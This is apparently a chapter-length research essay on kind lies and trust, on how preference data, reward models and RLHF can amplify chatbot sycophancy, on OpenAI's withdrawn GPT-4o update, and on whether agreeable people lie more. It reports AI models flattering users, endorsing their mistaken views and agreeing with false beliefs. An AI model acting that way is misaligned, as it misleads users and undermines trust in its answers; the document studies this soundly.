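Kind lies have another drawback. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) distinguish trust based on benevolence, confidence that someone means you well, from trust based on integrity, confidence that what they say is true. In their last study, 457 people learned how a partner had behaved in four rounds of a similar game. The partner had either lied every time to get another person more money or told the truth every time, leaving that person with less.

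Some participants then played a trust game in which any money they handed to their partner would grow, and the partner could return a share. Of those paired with the kind liar, 57% handed over the money, compared with 40% of those paired with the truth-teller.

The partner told the other participants whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even. They could rely on this report and receive $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, or have it checked and receive $1 for certain. Only 37% relied on the kind liar's report, compared with 57% for the truth-teller's.

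The same behavior thus made people more willing to depend on the partner but less willing to believe what the partner said. The first kind of trust came from the partner's kindness rather than from the lie. In an earlier study in the same paper, partners who helped someone by telling the truth earned about as much of this trust as those who helped by lying (4.71 and 4.68 on a seven-point scale).

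Kind lies are less kind when a speaker talks to the same people repeatedly, because those people lose the second kind of trust. Suppose Ann hears four poems that deserve 0, 1, 2 and 3 hearts. If she tells each poet the truth, they expect 1.5 hearts on average. If she calls every poem good and the poets believe her, they expect 2.5. But once they find out that she says this to everybody, they learn nothing from her praise, and each expects the average of 1.5. The two weaker poets then feel better than if she had told them the truth, and the two stronger poets feel worse by the same total amount.

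Under the formula, a speaker whose habits are well known can't make listeners happier on average by shading the truth. She can only move happiness from one listener to another. Shading the truth could still be worthwhile if bad news hurts more than good news pleases, but the formula leaves out that difference because it counts every heart equally.

### Why people still want unconditional honesty

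People can approve of kind lies and still say honesty is the best policy. Jensen, Levine and colleagues explain why in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*. A kind lie benefits the listener a little, but a harmful lie is the worst outcome and the one listeners fear most, and someone who always tells the truth will never tell one.

In their first study, 199 people read about an employee who asks a colleague, just before an important presentation, how he looks in a suit that doesn't fit. When participants knew that the employee had nothing else to wear, 55% thought a lie was the most ethical answer. When they knew that he could change, 78% favored the truth. Although the right answer seemed to depend on whether he could change, only 29% of participants who didn't know this thought the colleague should find out first, while 58% thought the colleague should just tell the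 truth.

Jensen and colleagues then ran several experiments on how people see a speaker who checks the consequences before deciding whether to be honest. Participants rated such speakers as less moral than those who told the truth without checking, and in one experiment they relied less on the checkers' advice. They also overestimated how often checkers would tell harmful lies. In a coin-flip game, they guessed that someone who checked would do so about 25% of the time, but of the 78 real players who checked and learned that the truth would help the other person, only 1 lied.

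The last experiment tested the explanation directly. Some of the speakers who checked had committed in advance to saying whatever would help the other person, so they could tell kind lies but not harmful ones. Participants rated both these speakers and the unconditionally honest ones 5.34 out of 7. When there was no such commitment, the speakers who checked scored 4.69 and the unconditionally honest ones 5.41.

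Whether people approve of a lie also depends heavily on whether the listener could use the truth. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Levine in which about two thirds of participants thought lying was more ethical when the truth would hurt immediately and do no good later. When the truth would hurt but also be useful, 89% preferred honesty. A painful truth is usually useful when someone asks a doctor about a symptom or a colleague about a budget.

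## The case that preference data and reward models create the tradeoff

A speaker has to choose between comfort and truth when only confirming a false belief will comfort the listener. If chatbots also agree with mistaken users in other situations, their training may be responsible. The most detailed version of this explanation starts with preference data. In this account, raters slightly favor replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning turns the slight preference into a strong tendency. Each step has a formula, so we can calculate how much a small bias should grow.

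### From votes to scores

Developers usually fit the reward model's scores to the raters' votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a rater compares two replies, *y* and *y′*, to the same message *x*, and *r* is the score of each, then

*P*(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)]))

The expected vote split depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each reply should win half the votes, and if *y* scores one point higher, it should win 73% of them. The gap can also be calculated from the vote split, because it is the natural logarithm of the odds that *y* wins.

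Suppose that when the user is confidently wrong, raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 55% to 45%. The odds are 55/45, or about 1.22, and the natural logarithm of that is about 0.20, so a reward model that fits these votes will score the agreeing answer about 0.20 higher.

### From scores to behavior

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more common. A chatbot that did nothing but maximize its score could end up producing odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore also penalize it for moving away from the model it started as, the reference model. The penalty is a number *β* multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. The best balance between score and penalty is

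*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *π*ref is the reference model's probability of giving the reply, *π* is the trained model's, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller *β* means a weaker penalty and a bigger change.

In the example, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/*β*), which is about 7.4 when *β* is 0.1. If a model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so it now agrees about 65% of the time.

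The table shows how often the same model would agree after training, for other votes and other penalties.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% | over 99% |

With a weak penalty, training makes the chatbot agree almost every time if a modest majority of raters prefer agreement. If raters slightly prefer correction, the same training makes it almost never agree.

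Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training increases agreement with false beliefs when replies that agree earn more reward than replies that correct the user. The increase also depends on how the model behaved before training. If it never agreed with mistaken users, the reward has no such agreement to amplify.

They also showed that a strong dislike can outweigh many mild preferences when the optimization is light. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and raters prefer them to the correction 55% of the time. The tenth is blatant flattery, which raters prefer only 5% of the time. The average gap is then −0.11, in favor of correction, and very light training would make the model agree slightly less. With *β* at 0.1, though, training almost eliminates the blatant flattery but makes the mild kind more common,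 and the model's rate of agreement rises from 20% to about 63%. Raters who object only to blatant flattery could therefore end up with a chatbot that flatters them more subtly.

### How warmth and agreement get each other's credit

The example so far has involved only agreement. Warmth also affects the vote because a rater chooses a whole reply rather than voting separately on its tone and content.

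Suppose that every warm reply in the data agrees with the user, every cool reply corrects the user, and the warm replies win 55% to 45%. The 0.20 advantage could come from warmth, agreement or any mixture of the two, and the votes would be the same. If the reward model attributes half of it to each, agreement adds 0.10 to the reward. With *β* at 0.1, that is enough to raise the rate of agreement from 20% to about 40%, even if the raters cared only about tone. Conversely, if the raters cared only about agreement, the same split would make the chatbot friendlier as well as more likely to agree.

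Real data is never this lopsided, but it may contain few kind corrections or curt agreements, the replies that would let a reward model distinguish warmth from agreement.

A model can also learn to agree too readily because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) points out that raters may have good reasons to reward agreement when the user's claim is valid, but that a model could still learn a broader link between agreement and reward. It would then tend to agree with users who are wrong, too.

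Asking raters to judge warmth separately might not solve the problem. In the experiment reported in *Bytes of a Feather* (2025), 1,000 people talked to AI assistants and found those that shared their opinions warmer, more competent and more trustworthy. If agreement itself makes a speaker seem warm, a score for perceived warmth will partly measure agreement.

Automated judges can also reward inappropriate agreement. Developers increasingly have a language model score replies against a written rubric, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics about kindness favor agreement. They searched for values that were likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic replies, and the 20 they found included empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing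 the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. That effect is small given that the researchers picked the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first large analysis of raters' choices. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered to the raters' choices with the others held constant.

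Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the worked example reflects a realistic bias. But raters also favored truthful replies. When the user is wrong, these two preferences conflict, and the analysis doesn't establish which has the larger effect.

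Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied that question in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies from competing models, and Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one.

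| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common outcome was that the two replies were equally validating. When they differed, people chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because people were choosing replies that agreed with true claims.

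The last column is more worrying, and it varies a great deal. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred validation when they were in the wrong about a moral or personal matter, while the raters for Community Alignment slightly preferred a challenge in those cases. Training on the first dataset would reward sycophancy on these questions, while training on the second would discourage it.

A conjecture by Shapira and colleagues could explain part of this difference. People who rate replies to their own messages may believe a mistake they made in the message, and so vote for replies that agree with it because they think those replies are correct. Independent raters are less likely to believe the same mistake. Chatbot Arena's results fit this idea, but the datasets also differ in instructions, users and the models that wrote the replies.

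### What reward models do with those choices

A bias in the votes matters only if reward models learn it. To test this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief and generated 128 replies to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

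These reward models therefore favored the truth on most questions. But agreement could still become more common overall, because a model that agrees 20% of the time has more room to go up than down. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 55% to 45% on 35% of questions, and prefer correction by the same margin on the rest. With *β* at 0.1, the model would agree 65% of the time on the first group and 3% on the second, or about 25% overall.

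The researchers also tested whether the scores predict behavior. They had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more replies made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

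The earlier results from Sharma and colleagues were more mixed. They studied the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, and its effect on sycophancy evidently depended on how it was applied. Best-of-N sampling with this model made an assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat the poem mistakes and to praise arguments that the user said they liked.

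They also wrote 266 messages in which a user states a common misconception. The reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The 95% may therefore reflect lower scores for short, unhelpful answers as much as higher scores for agreement. The researchers had also picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts, so these falsehoods were unusually convincing.

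### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

OpenAI added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

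Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to the testers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

This is the closest thing to a demonstration of the whole chain in a commercial product. It supports the training claim because changing the rewards made the model more sycophantic within a single update, and the older reward had apparently been limiting sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up data because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent information, and called its explanation an early assessment.

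The episode is also relevant to warmth, because OpenAI had designed ChatGPT's personality to be supportive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that desirable qualities like this one "can have unintended side effects".

### What users prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that those early users were not unusual. The researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time on average.

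The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot in eight rounds of live chat. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher. They also trusted it more, but they came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

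Another experiment separated the effects of warmth and agreement. Its 804 participants each imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Taking their side raised their rating of the reply by 0.64 points and their willingness to return by 0.83. The warm style had no reliable effect of its own on either measure. If the raters who produce preference data behave like these participants, they may prefer warm replies largely because those replies also express agreement.

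The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference could come from a dislike of criticism. They also concerned personal conflicts, where there is no known correct answer to check against. People might be less attached to a mistaken belief about a simple fact, such as the capital of France.

People also don't always reward agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) varied whether a chatbot complimented users and whether it adapted its position to theirs. Adapting made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and trustworthy, but it made a complimentary one seem less so. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that taking the participant's side raised confidence in the chatbot's integrity less when its style was warm. Perhaps people become suspicious when a speaker is friendly and also agrees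 with them. If so, they may reward warmth and agreement together less than the simple version of the argument assumes, and agreement in a neutral tone may be harder to notice.

### Is a bias that people share really an artifact?

If people like hearing that they are right, training on their preferences can reward agreement even when the method works as intended, so calling the tradeoff an artifact is misleading if it suggests a mistake. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on positive preferences and that no amount of preference data can remove it. Raters must reduce many considerations to a single choice between replies, and agreement is an easy stand-in for quality.

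The paper overstates the evidence that raters prefer sycophantic replies. It cites Sharma and colleagues as confirming that raters prefer them to correct ones at significant rates. But crowdworkers in that study tended to prefer a correction with an explanation, though less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot. In Community Alignment, raters making ordinary comparisons leaned slightly against validating some mistaken claims.

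In the worked example, the raters' 55% to 45% preference for agreement determines the direction of training, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Setting *β* at 0.05 produces a chatbot that agrees with mistaken users 93% of the time, which the raters didn't ask for and which overrides the 45% who preferred the correction.

What people like in the moment may also differ from what they want on reflection. Most participants in Levine's experiment, for instance, preferred honesty when a painful truth would be useful. People may also enjoy sycophancy for reasons other than its falsehoods. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment that separated the validation in a sycophantic conversation from the one-sided selection of facts. Participants enjoyed the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly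 because of the one-sided facts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most participants who had a choice preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because of its advice. A chatbot could perhaps make people feel understood without endorsing their mistakes.

It is fair to call the tradeoff an artifact of training, because developers choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how hard to optimize, and different choices give different results. But the word would be misleading if it suggested a rare accident, since any company that trains on immediate approval is likely to produce the same bias and will have little commercial reason to remove it.

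### What preference training can't explain

Preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. The formula also implies an earlier source, because it multiplies the odds that a model starts with. The 20% in the worked example must therefore predate preference training.

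The warmth experiment is also a problem for this explanation. It increased errors without any new preference training, and a reward for agreement can't explain the errors on plain questions.

Training on preferences can even make models more honest. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had models play a guide who advises a tourist choosing among three mushrooms. Each color and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. If spots are worth 1 point and the best mushroom is spotted, "Spots are +1" is both true and helpful, while "Spots are +2" is false but still leads the tourist to the right choice.

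The researchers compared two models, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with their preference-trained versions. When the models could choose from 30 statements, both trained versions were more truthful and more helpful than the originals. In a second test, the models had to either make a given statement or stay silent, and the statement was often false but helpful or true but misleading. The original models favored helpfulness over honesty, while the trained versions balanced the two more evenly.

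Helpfulness here means improving the tourist's decision, not being warm. The tourist has no mistaken belief to defend or feelings to protect, so the raters' preference for agreement has no effect. The trained versions had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which may account for some of the improvement. The result is evidence against the idea that preference training makes models less honest in general, but it leaves open whether it does so when the truth is unwelcome.

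Even in this game, honesty depended on more than training. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, most made more false statements, and far more of those false statements were helpful. GPT-4 was truthful every time and still generally helpful, so the task didn't force the models to choose between the two.

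## Do warm and agreeable people lie more?

A chatbot learns first from text written mostly by people, and then from people's preferences. If warm people are less honest than others, a model that learns to sound like them could also learn to lie like them. Whether they are less honest depends on the kind of lie. A salesman who hides a fault in a car lies for gain, while a friend who praises a bad poem lies to be kind. Psychologists study these lies with different tasks, and a trait that predicts fewer lies of one kind can predict more of the other.

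### Lying for money

Researchers study lying for gain with games in which participants can cheat without being caught. In a typical game, a participant rolls a die in private and reports whether it showed a four, earning €5 for a "yes" and nothing for a "no". The researchers can't tell whether any particular person lied, but they can estimate how many people in a group were prepared to lie by comparing the share of "yes" reports with the one in six expected from a fair die.

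Let *p* be the chance of the winning result and *d* the share of people who would say "yes" whatever they rolled. Everyone else says "yes" only after really winning, so

*P*(yes) = *d* + (1 − *d*) · *p*

Suppose 1,000 people play and 400 say "yes". With *p* at 1/6, the formula gives a *d* of 0.28, so 280 people would have said "yes" whatever they rolled, and 120 of the 720 honest players rolled a four. Chance alone would produce about 167 fours, which leaves 233 "yes" answers that were lies. The other 47 would-be liars rolled a four and didn't need to lie.

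Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, pooled the raw data from 16 studies of this kind, with 5,002 responses. They estimated that about 26% of people were prepared to lie. They then estimated how this proportion varied with scores on personality questionnaires and expressed each link as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and 0.5 means that the odds of being prepared to lie halve with each standard deviation increase in the trait. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people.

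| Trait | Odds ratio, trait alone | Odds ratio, with Honesty-Humility and other traits included |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Big Five agreeableness | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| HEXACO agreeableness | 0.91 | 1.09 |

Honesty-Humility, the HEXACO trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, had by far the strongest link to lying. About 38% of people who scored one standard deviation below average on it were willing to lie, compared with 15% of those one standard deviation above.

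People who scored higher on Big Five agreeableness were also less likely to cheat. The odds ratio was 0.75 per standard deviation, so if 25% of people with average agreeableness would lie, about 31% of those one standard deviation below average would, and about 20% of those one above. But this link almost vanished once the researchers controlled for Honesty-Humility, and HEXACO agreeableness had little or no link to cheating even without that adjustment.

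The two versions of agreeableness probably differ because the short Costa and McCrae inventory used for the Big Five scores includes straightforwardness and modesty in agreeableness, while HEXACO counts them under Honesty-Humility. The gentler qualities that remain in HEXACO agreeableness, such as patience and forgiveness, seem to have almost no bearing on whether someone will lie for €5.

In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) checked whether the result depends on which questionnaire is used. They compared six measures of Big Five agreeableness in a dataset of 1,916 people, with two cheating tasks about five weeks apart. Several, but not all, of the measures predicted cheating. None improved predictions that already used Honesty-Humility, whereas adding Honesty-Humility improved predictions from every agreeableness measure. The researchers warn against assuming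 that scales with the same name measure the same thing.

Some Honesty-Humility items ask people outright whether they would steal or use counterfeit money, but these items don't fully explain why the trait predicts cheating. The items on modesty predicted cheating about as well as the items on fairness, with odds ratios of 0.64 and 0.63. Heck and colleagues also found that the link was no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the game, so people weren't just trying to be consistent with their answers. *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) found that people behave fairly consistently from one cheating task to another, as they should if honesty is a lasting trait.

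### What a separate honesty factor would mean

In the pooled data, agreeable people show no sign of cheating more than others, and on the Big Five measure of agreeableness they cheat somewhat less. We would expect them to cheat more if kindness and honesty were opposed in people's characters.

Psychologists still disagree about whether honesty is a trait of its own. In the HEXACO personality model it is, so knowing that someone is patient and forgiving does little to predict whether they are honest. The model implies that plenty of warm people cheat and plenty never would. Denissen, Soto and colleagues tried to build a separate scale for honesty and its opposites (*Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*, 2021), but it overlapped too much with an existing agreeableness scale. They concluded that honesty is best measured as one part of agreeableness. If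 they are right, kind people tend to be more honest than average, partly because agreeableness is defined to include honesty.

A person can be both very warm and very honest. Whatever makes someone warm doesn't appear to weaken their general commitment to telling the truth.

But a die-rolling game is a poor model of a conversation with someone who is upset. Players can earn more money by lying, but nobody's feelings depend on what they report, so warmth gives them no particular reason to lie.

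### Lying to a grieving writer

Lupoli, Oveis and Jampol (2017), in *Lying Because We Care*, tested a situation in which warmth does give people a reason to lie. In their first study, 401 students read a poor essay, supposedly by a student at another university, and rated it in private. They then read a personal message from the writer. Half read that the writer's cousin, who had been their best friend in childhood, had died two days earlier, and the rest read about a trip to buy groceries.

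The researchers told all the students that the writer could revise the essay before entering it in a contest for a small prize, and that their feedback would help. The students then reread the essay and gave new ratings that they knew the writer would see. The researchers counted any shared rating that was higher than the private one as a prosocial lie.

Students who had read about the death raised their rating of the essay's quality by 4.75 points out of 100, while the others raised theirs by 1.20. On a combined measure of three ratings, the groups differed by 0.37 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

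This is mild flattery. Readers in a pretest had given the essay about 45 out of 100, and a few extra points would not convince the writer that it was good. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the students who read about the death were more generous because of what they had just learned about the writer, not because they were warmer by nature. The message about the death resembles the remark "I'm feeling down about everything lately", which Ibrahim and colleagues added to some of their questions.

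The students who read about the death also said it was more important to them to avoid hurting the writer, but that concern explains only about 0.02 of the 0.31-point difference between the groups on the combined measure. The message had no reliable effect on how important they thought it was to give honest feedback or to help the writer improve. They apparently valued honesty as much as the other students did but still gave more inflated ratings.

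Some of the inflation may have been sincere. Students who had read about the death also saw the writer as warmer, more competent and more trustworthy, and perhaps they thought better of the essay on a second reading. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for these impressions. But the students didn't privately rate the essay a second time, so it is hard to tell whether they lied to be kind or had come to judge it more generously. More generous judgement would make the feedback less accurate without making it dishonest.

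### Compassionate people and compassionate moments

The second study measured compassion as a lasting trait and used no sad message. 139 online workers filled in two questionnaires about their concern for others, then rated a poor essay by another worker, first privately and then for the writer to see. More compassionate people inflated their feedback more, but the correlation was only 0.17, and with so few participants it was barely distinguishable from zero.

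Compassionate workers cared more about sparing the writer's feelings, and that concern was associated with more inflation. But they also cared more about giving honest feedback and helping the writer improve, and those who cared about honest feedback inflated less. Only the concern for feelings reliably helped to explain the link between compassion and inflation. Still, compassion seems to give people reasons for candor as well as flattery, which may be why the overall correlation was so small.

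The third study tested lies that earned money rather than lies that spared someone's feelings. Lupoli and colleagues showed 432 students either neutral images or a short film and pictures of suffering, including starving children. The students then saw 200 squares filled with dots, each for one second, and reported which half of each square contained more dots. Answering "right" paid ten times as much as answering "left", whichever answer was correct. The money went either to the student or to a charity that supplies mosquito nets.

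In 68 of the squares, the left half clearly had more dots. When the charity stood to gain, students who had seen the images of suffering answered "right" to 43.3 of these on average, compared with 39.2 for the other students. When the students themselves stood to gain, the images made no reliable difference (36.6 compared with 39.4), so compassion didn't make people lie more in general. The increase in lying for the charity remained after the researchers adjusted for agreeableness and the other Big Five traits.

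The students lied to the researchers to benefit strangers who would never know. These are not prosocial lies in the sense used for Tom and Priya, because the researchers gained nothing from being lied to.

All the participants in Lupoli and colleagues' studies were dealing with strangers. The researchers suspect that compassion has a stronger effect between friends, since people feel more compassion for those close to them. They also suggest that compassion might make people more honest if the truth would do the listener far more good than harm, but they didn't test this because the prize in their contest was small.

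Later work suggests that people do consider who is listening. *I Like the Food You Made!* tested whether people save kind lies for those who handle the truth badly and are honest with those who want to improve. It found that overly positive feedback went most often to people who wanted to excel and handled failure badly, even though they may have had the most use for the truth.

People may also want this kind of selective treatment more for others than for themselves. In *Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025), participants generally preferred honest feedback but were more willing to choose a kind liar for someone who takes criticism badly.

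### Honest people tell kind lies too

Paul, Lee and Ashton (2022), in *Who tells prosocial lies?*, repeated the essay task with the HEXACO questionnaire. People high in Honesty-Humility tended to inflate their feedback slightly more than others, and so did people high in HEXACO agreeableness. If kind lies were a sign of weak honesty, people who refuse to cheat for money should have given franker feedback instead.

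Reinhardt, Mikesch and colleagues (2024), in *Close replication of Paul, Lee, and Ashton (2022)*, again found the links with Honesty-Humility and agreeableness among 324 people, but neither link held up when they analyzed the two traits together. They concluded that the link with Honesty-Humility is probably weaker than the original study suggested, but at least as strong as the link with agreeableness.

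The same trait can thus predict fewer selfish lies and, if anything, slightly more kind ones. A researcher could infer little about whether someone can be trusted with money just from how often they flatter a poor writer.

In *Cheating to benefit others?*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2023) ran two studies to test whether people high in Honesty-Humility simply care about others and will lie whenever it helps someone. In the second, 737 people in Britain silently chose a number from one to eight, then saw a random number on the screen and reported whether the two matched. A "yes" paid £4 to the participant, to a stranger with an average income or to a stranger below the poverty line.

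People high in Honesty-Humility mostly refused to lie, even for the poor stranger. The odds ratios for lying were 0.64 when participants would keep the money, 0.67 when it would go to the average earner and 0.59 when it would go to the poor stranger. An earlier study of 775 people in Germany was less clear. The link between Honesty-Humility and lying was weakest when a children's charity would benefit, with a ratio of 0.92, but the differences between conditions could have been due to chance. In an experiment by Klein and others, the link was about half as strong when only another participant gained. Thielmann and colleagues cite this experiment and therefore do not conclude that honest people never make exceptions for others.

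Many people do make such exceptions. In an experiment modelled on remote work, Babin and Chauhan (2024), in *Replication*, found that participants misreported most when the money went to a charity.

Oddly, people who won't misreport a number to help someone poor will overrate an essay to please a stranger. One possible explanation is that the quality of an essay, unlike the number, is a matter of opinion, so overrating it may not feel like lying. Another is that frank feedback hurts the listener directly, while an honest "no" in the number game only leaves a stranger without a bonus.

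If honest people are lenient only about matters of opinion, they should still tell a sad friend that the Earth is round, but they might not if they are lenient to avoid hurting people. The essay studies don't show which explanation is right, because in none of them did participants have to choose between comforting someone and stating a plain fact.

### Compassion or politeness?

Compassion and politeness, the two aspects of agreeableness, could each lead to a kind lie. A compassionate person might praise a bad essay because the writer is grieving, and a polite person might praise it because it is rude to tell a stranger their work is poor.

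Politeness and compassion can predict different behavior in economic games. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* linked politeness, but not compassion, to kinder choices when participants divided money themselves. When participants instead watch one stranger treat another unfairly, compassion better predicts who will spend their own money to compensate the victim. Polite people tend to follow the rules of fair dealing, while compassionate people tend to respond to someone else's misfortune.

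Flattering a grieving writer looks more like helping a victim than like dividing money fairly, which suggests that compassion is the main cause of the flattery. Lupoli and colleagues' results support this. They found more inflated feedback both from people who were compassionate by nature and from people who had just been moved by someone's loss. Compassion is also the aspect of agreeableness closest to warmth in DeYoung and colleagues' analysis.

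Politeness may still contribute. The students who read only about grocery shopping had no special reason to pity the writer, but they raised their recommendation of the essay by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. Those who read about the death raised theirs by 0.42. More than half of the flattery therefore occurred without the sad story, and ordinary manners could explain that part. The weak link between Honesty-Humility and kind lies would also fit this explanation, because Honesty-Humility has a lot in common with politeness.

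None of the essay studies directly compared compassion and politeness. A researcher could do so by measuring both and varying how much the writer minds criticism. If people inflate their ratings out of compassion, they should mostly stop when the writer plainly doesn't mind criticism. If they do it out of politeness, they should inflate their ratings for that writer too, because rudeness still breaks social norms.

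Until someone does this, studies that use only total agreeableness scores will be hard to interpret, because the total combines one aspect that seems to encourage kind lies with another that overlaps with honesty about money.

### Less honest only where the truth would hurt

Kind lies could strongly affect a simple count of lies, because small lies are much more common than serious ones. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, a 2025 study, participants reported telling an average of 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big lies a day. Those who reported more big lies also cheated slightly more in a word puzzle, with a correlation of 0.15. A warm person who told one extra white lie a day could therefore look much less honest than average without being more likely to cheat.

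There is little direct evidence on whether warm people tell more white lies in daily life. *Everybody Else Is Doing It* describes earlier research on personality and everyday lying as mixed, and it mentions anxiety and neuroticism but not agreeableness. White lies are also not always kind, as when someone invents a traffic jam to excuse being late.

The evidence suggests that warm people are no less honest in general, but are slightly more willing to shade the truth when it would hurt someone. The first claim is well supported by studies of thousands of people who could have lied for real money. The second rests largely on one task, in which people rate a stranger's poor essay, and on correlations that are small or uncertain. No one has yet shown that compassionate people rate good essays accurately but inflate their ratings of bad ones, which would be the clearest sign that they shade the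 truth to avoid hurting someone.

The listener's situation may also matter more than the speaker's character. In Lupoli and colleagues' studies, reading about a death raised inflation by 0.37 standard deviations, while being one standard deviation more compassionate by nature was associated with an increase of only about 0.17. The comparison is rough because the samples and essays differed, but it suggests that people of ordinary warmth will soften their verdict for someone who is grieving.

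## Do agreeable people conform and obey more?

The students in Lupoli and colleagues' studies faced no pressure to overrate a grieving writer's essay. But a user who insists on a wrong answer puts pressure on a chatbot, much as a group pressures a lone dissenter or a boss pressures a reluctant employee. Psychologists have studied conformity and obedience in people since the mid-twentieth century. If agreeable people give in to such pressure more easily, warmth could make a speaker less truthful even if the speaker has no general willingness to lie.

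### Judging lines in a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each participant sat among several others who were secretly working for Asch. On some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. The task was easy, but in one experiment 123 participants got 36.8% of those rounds wrong.

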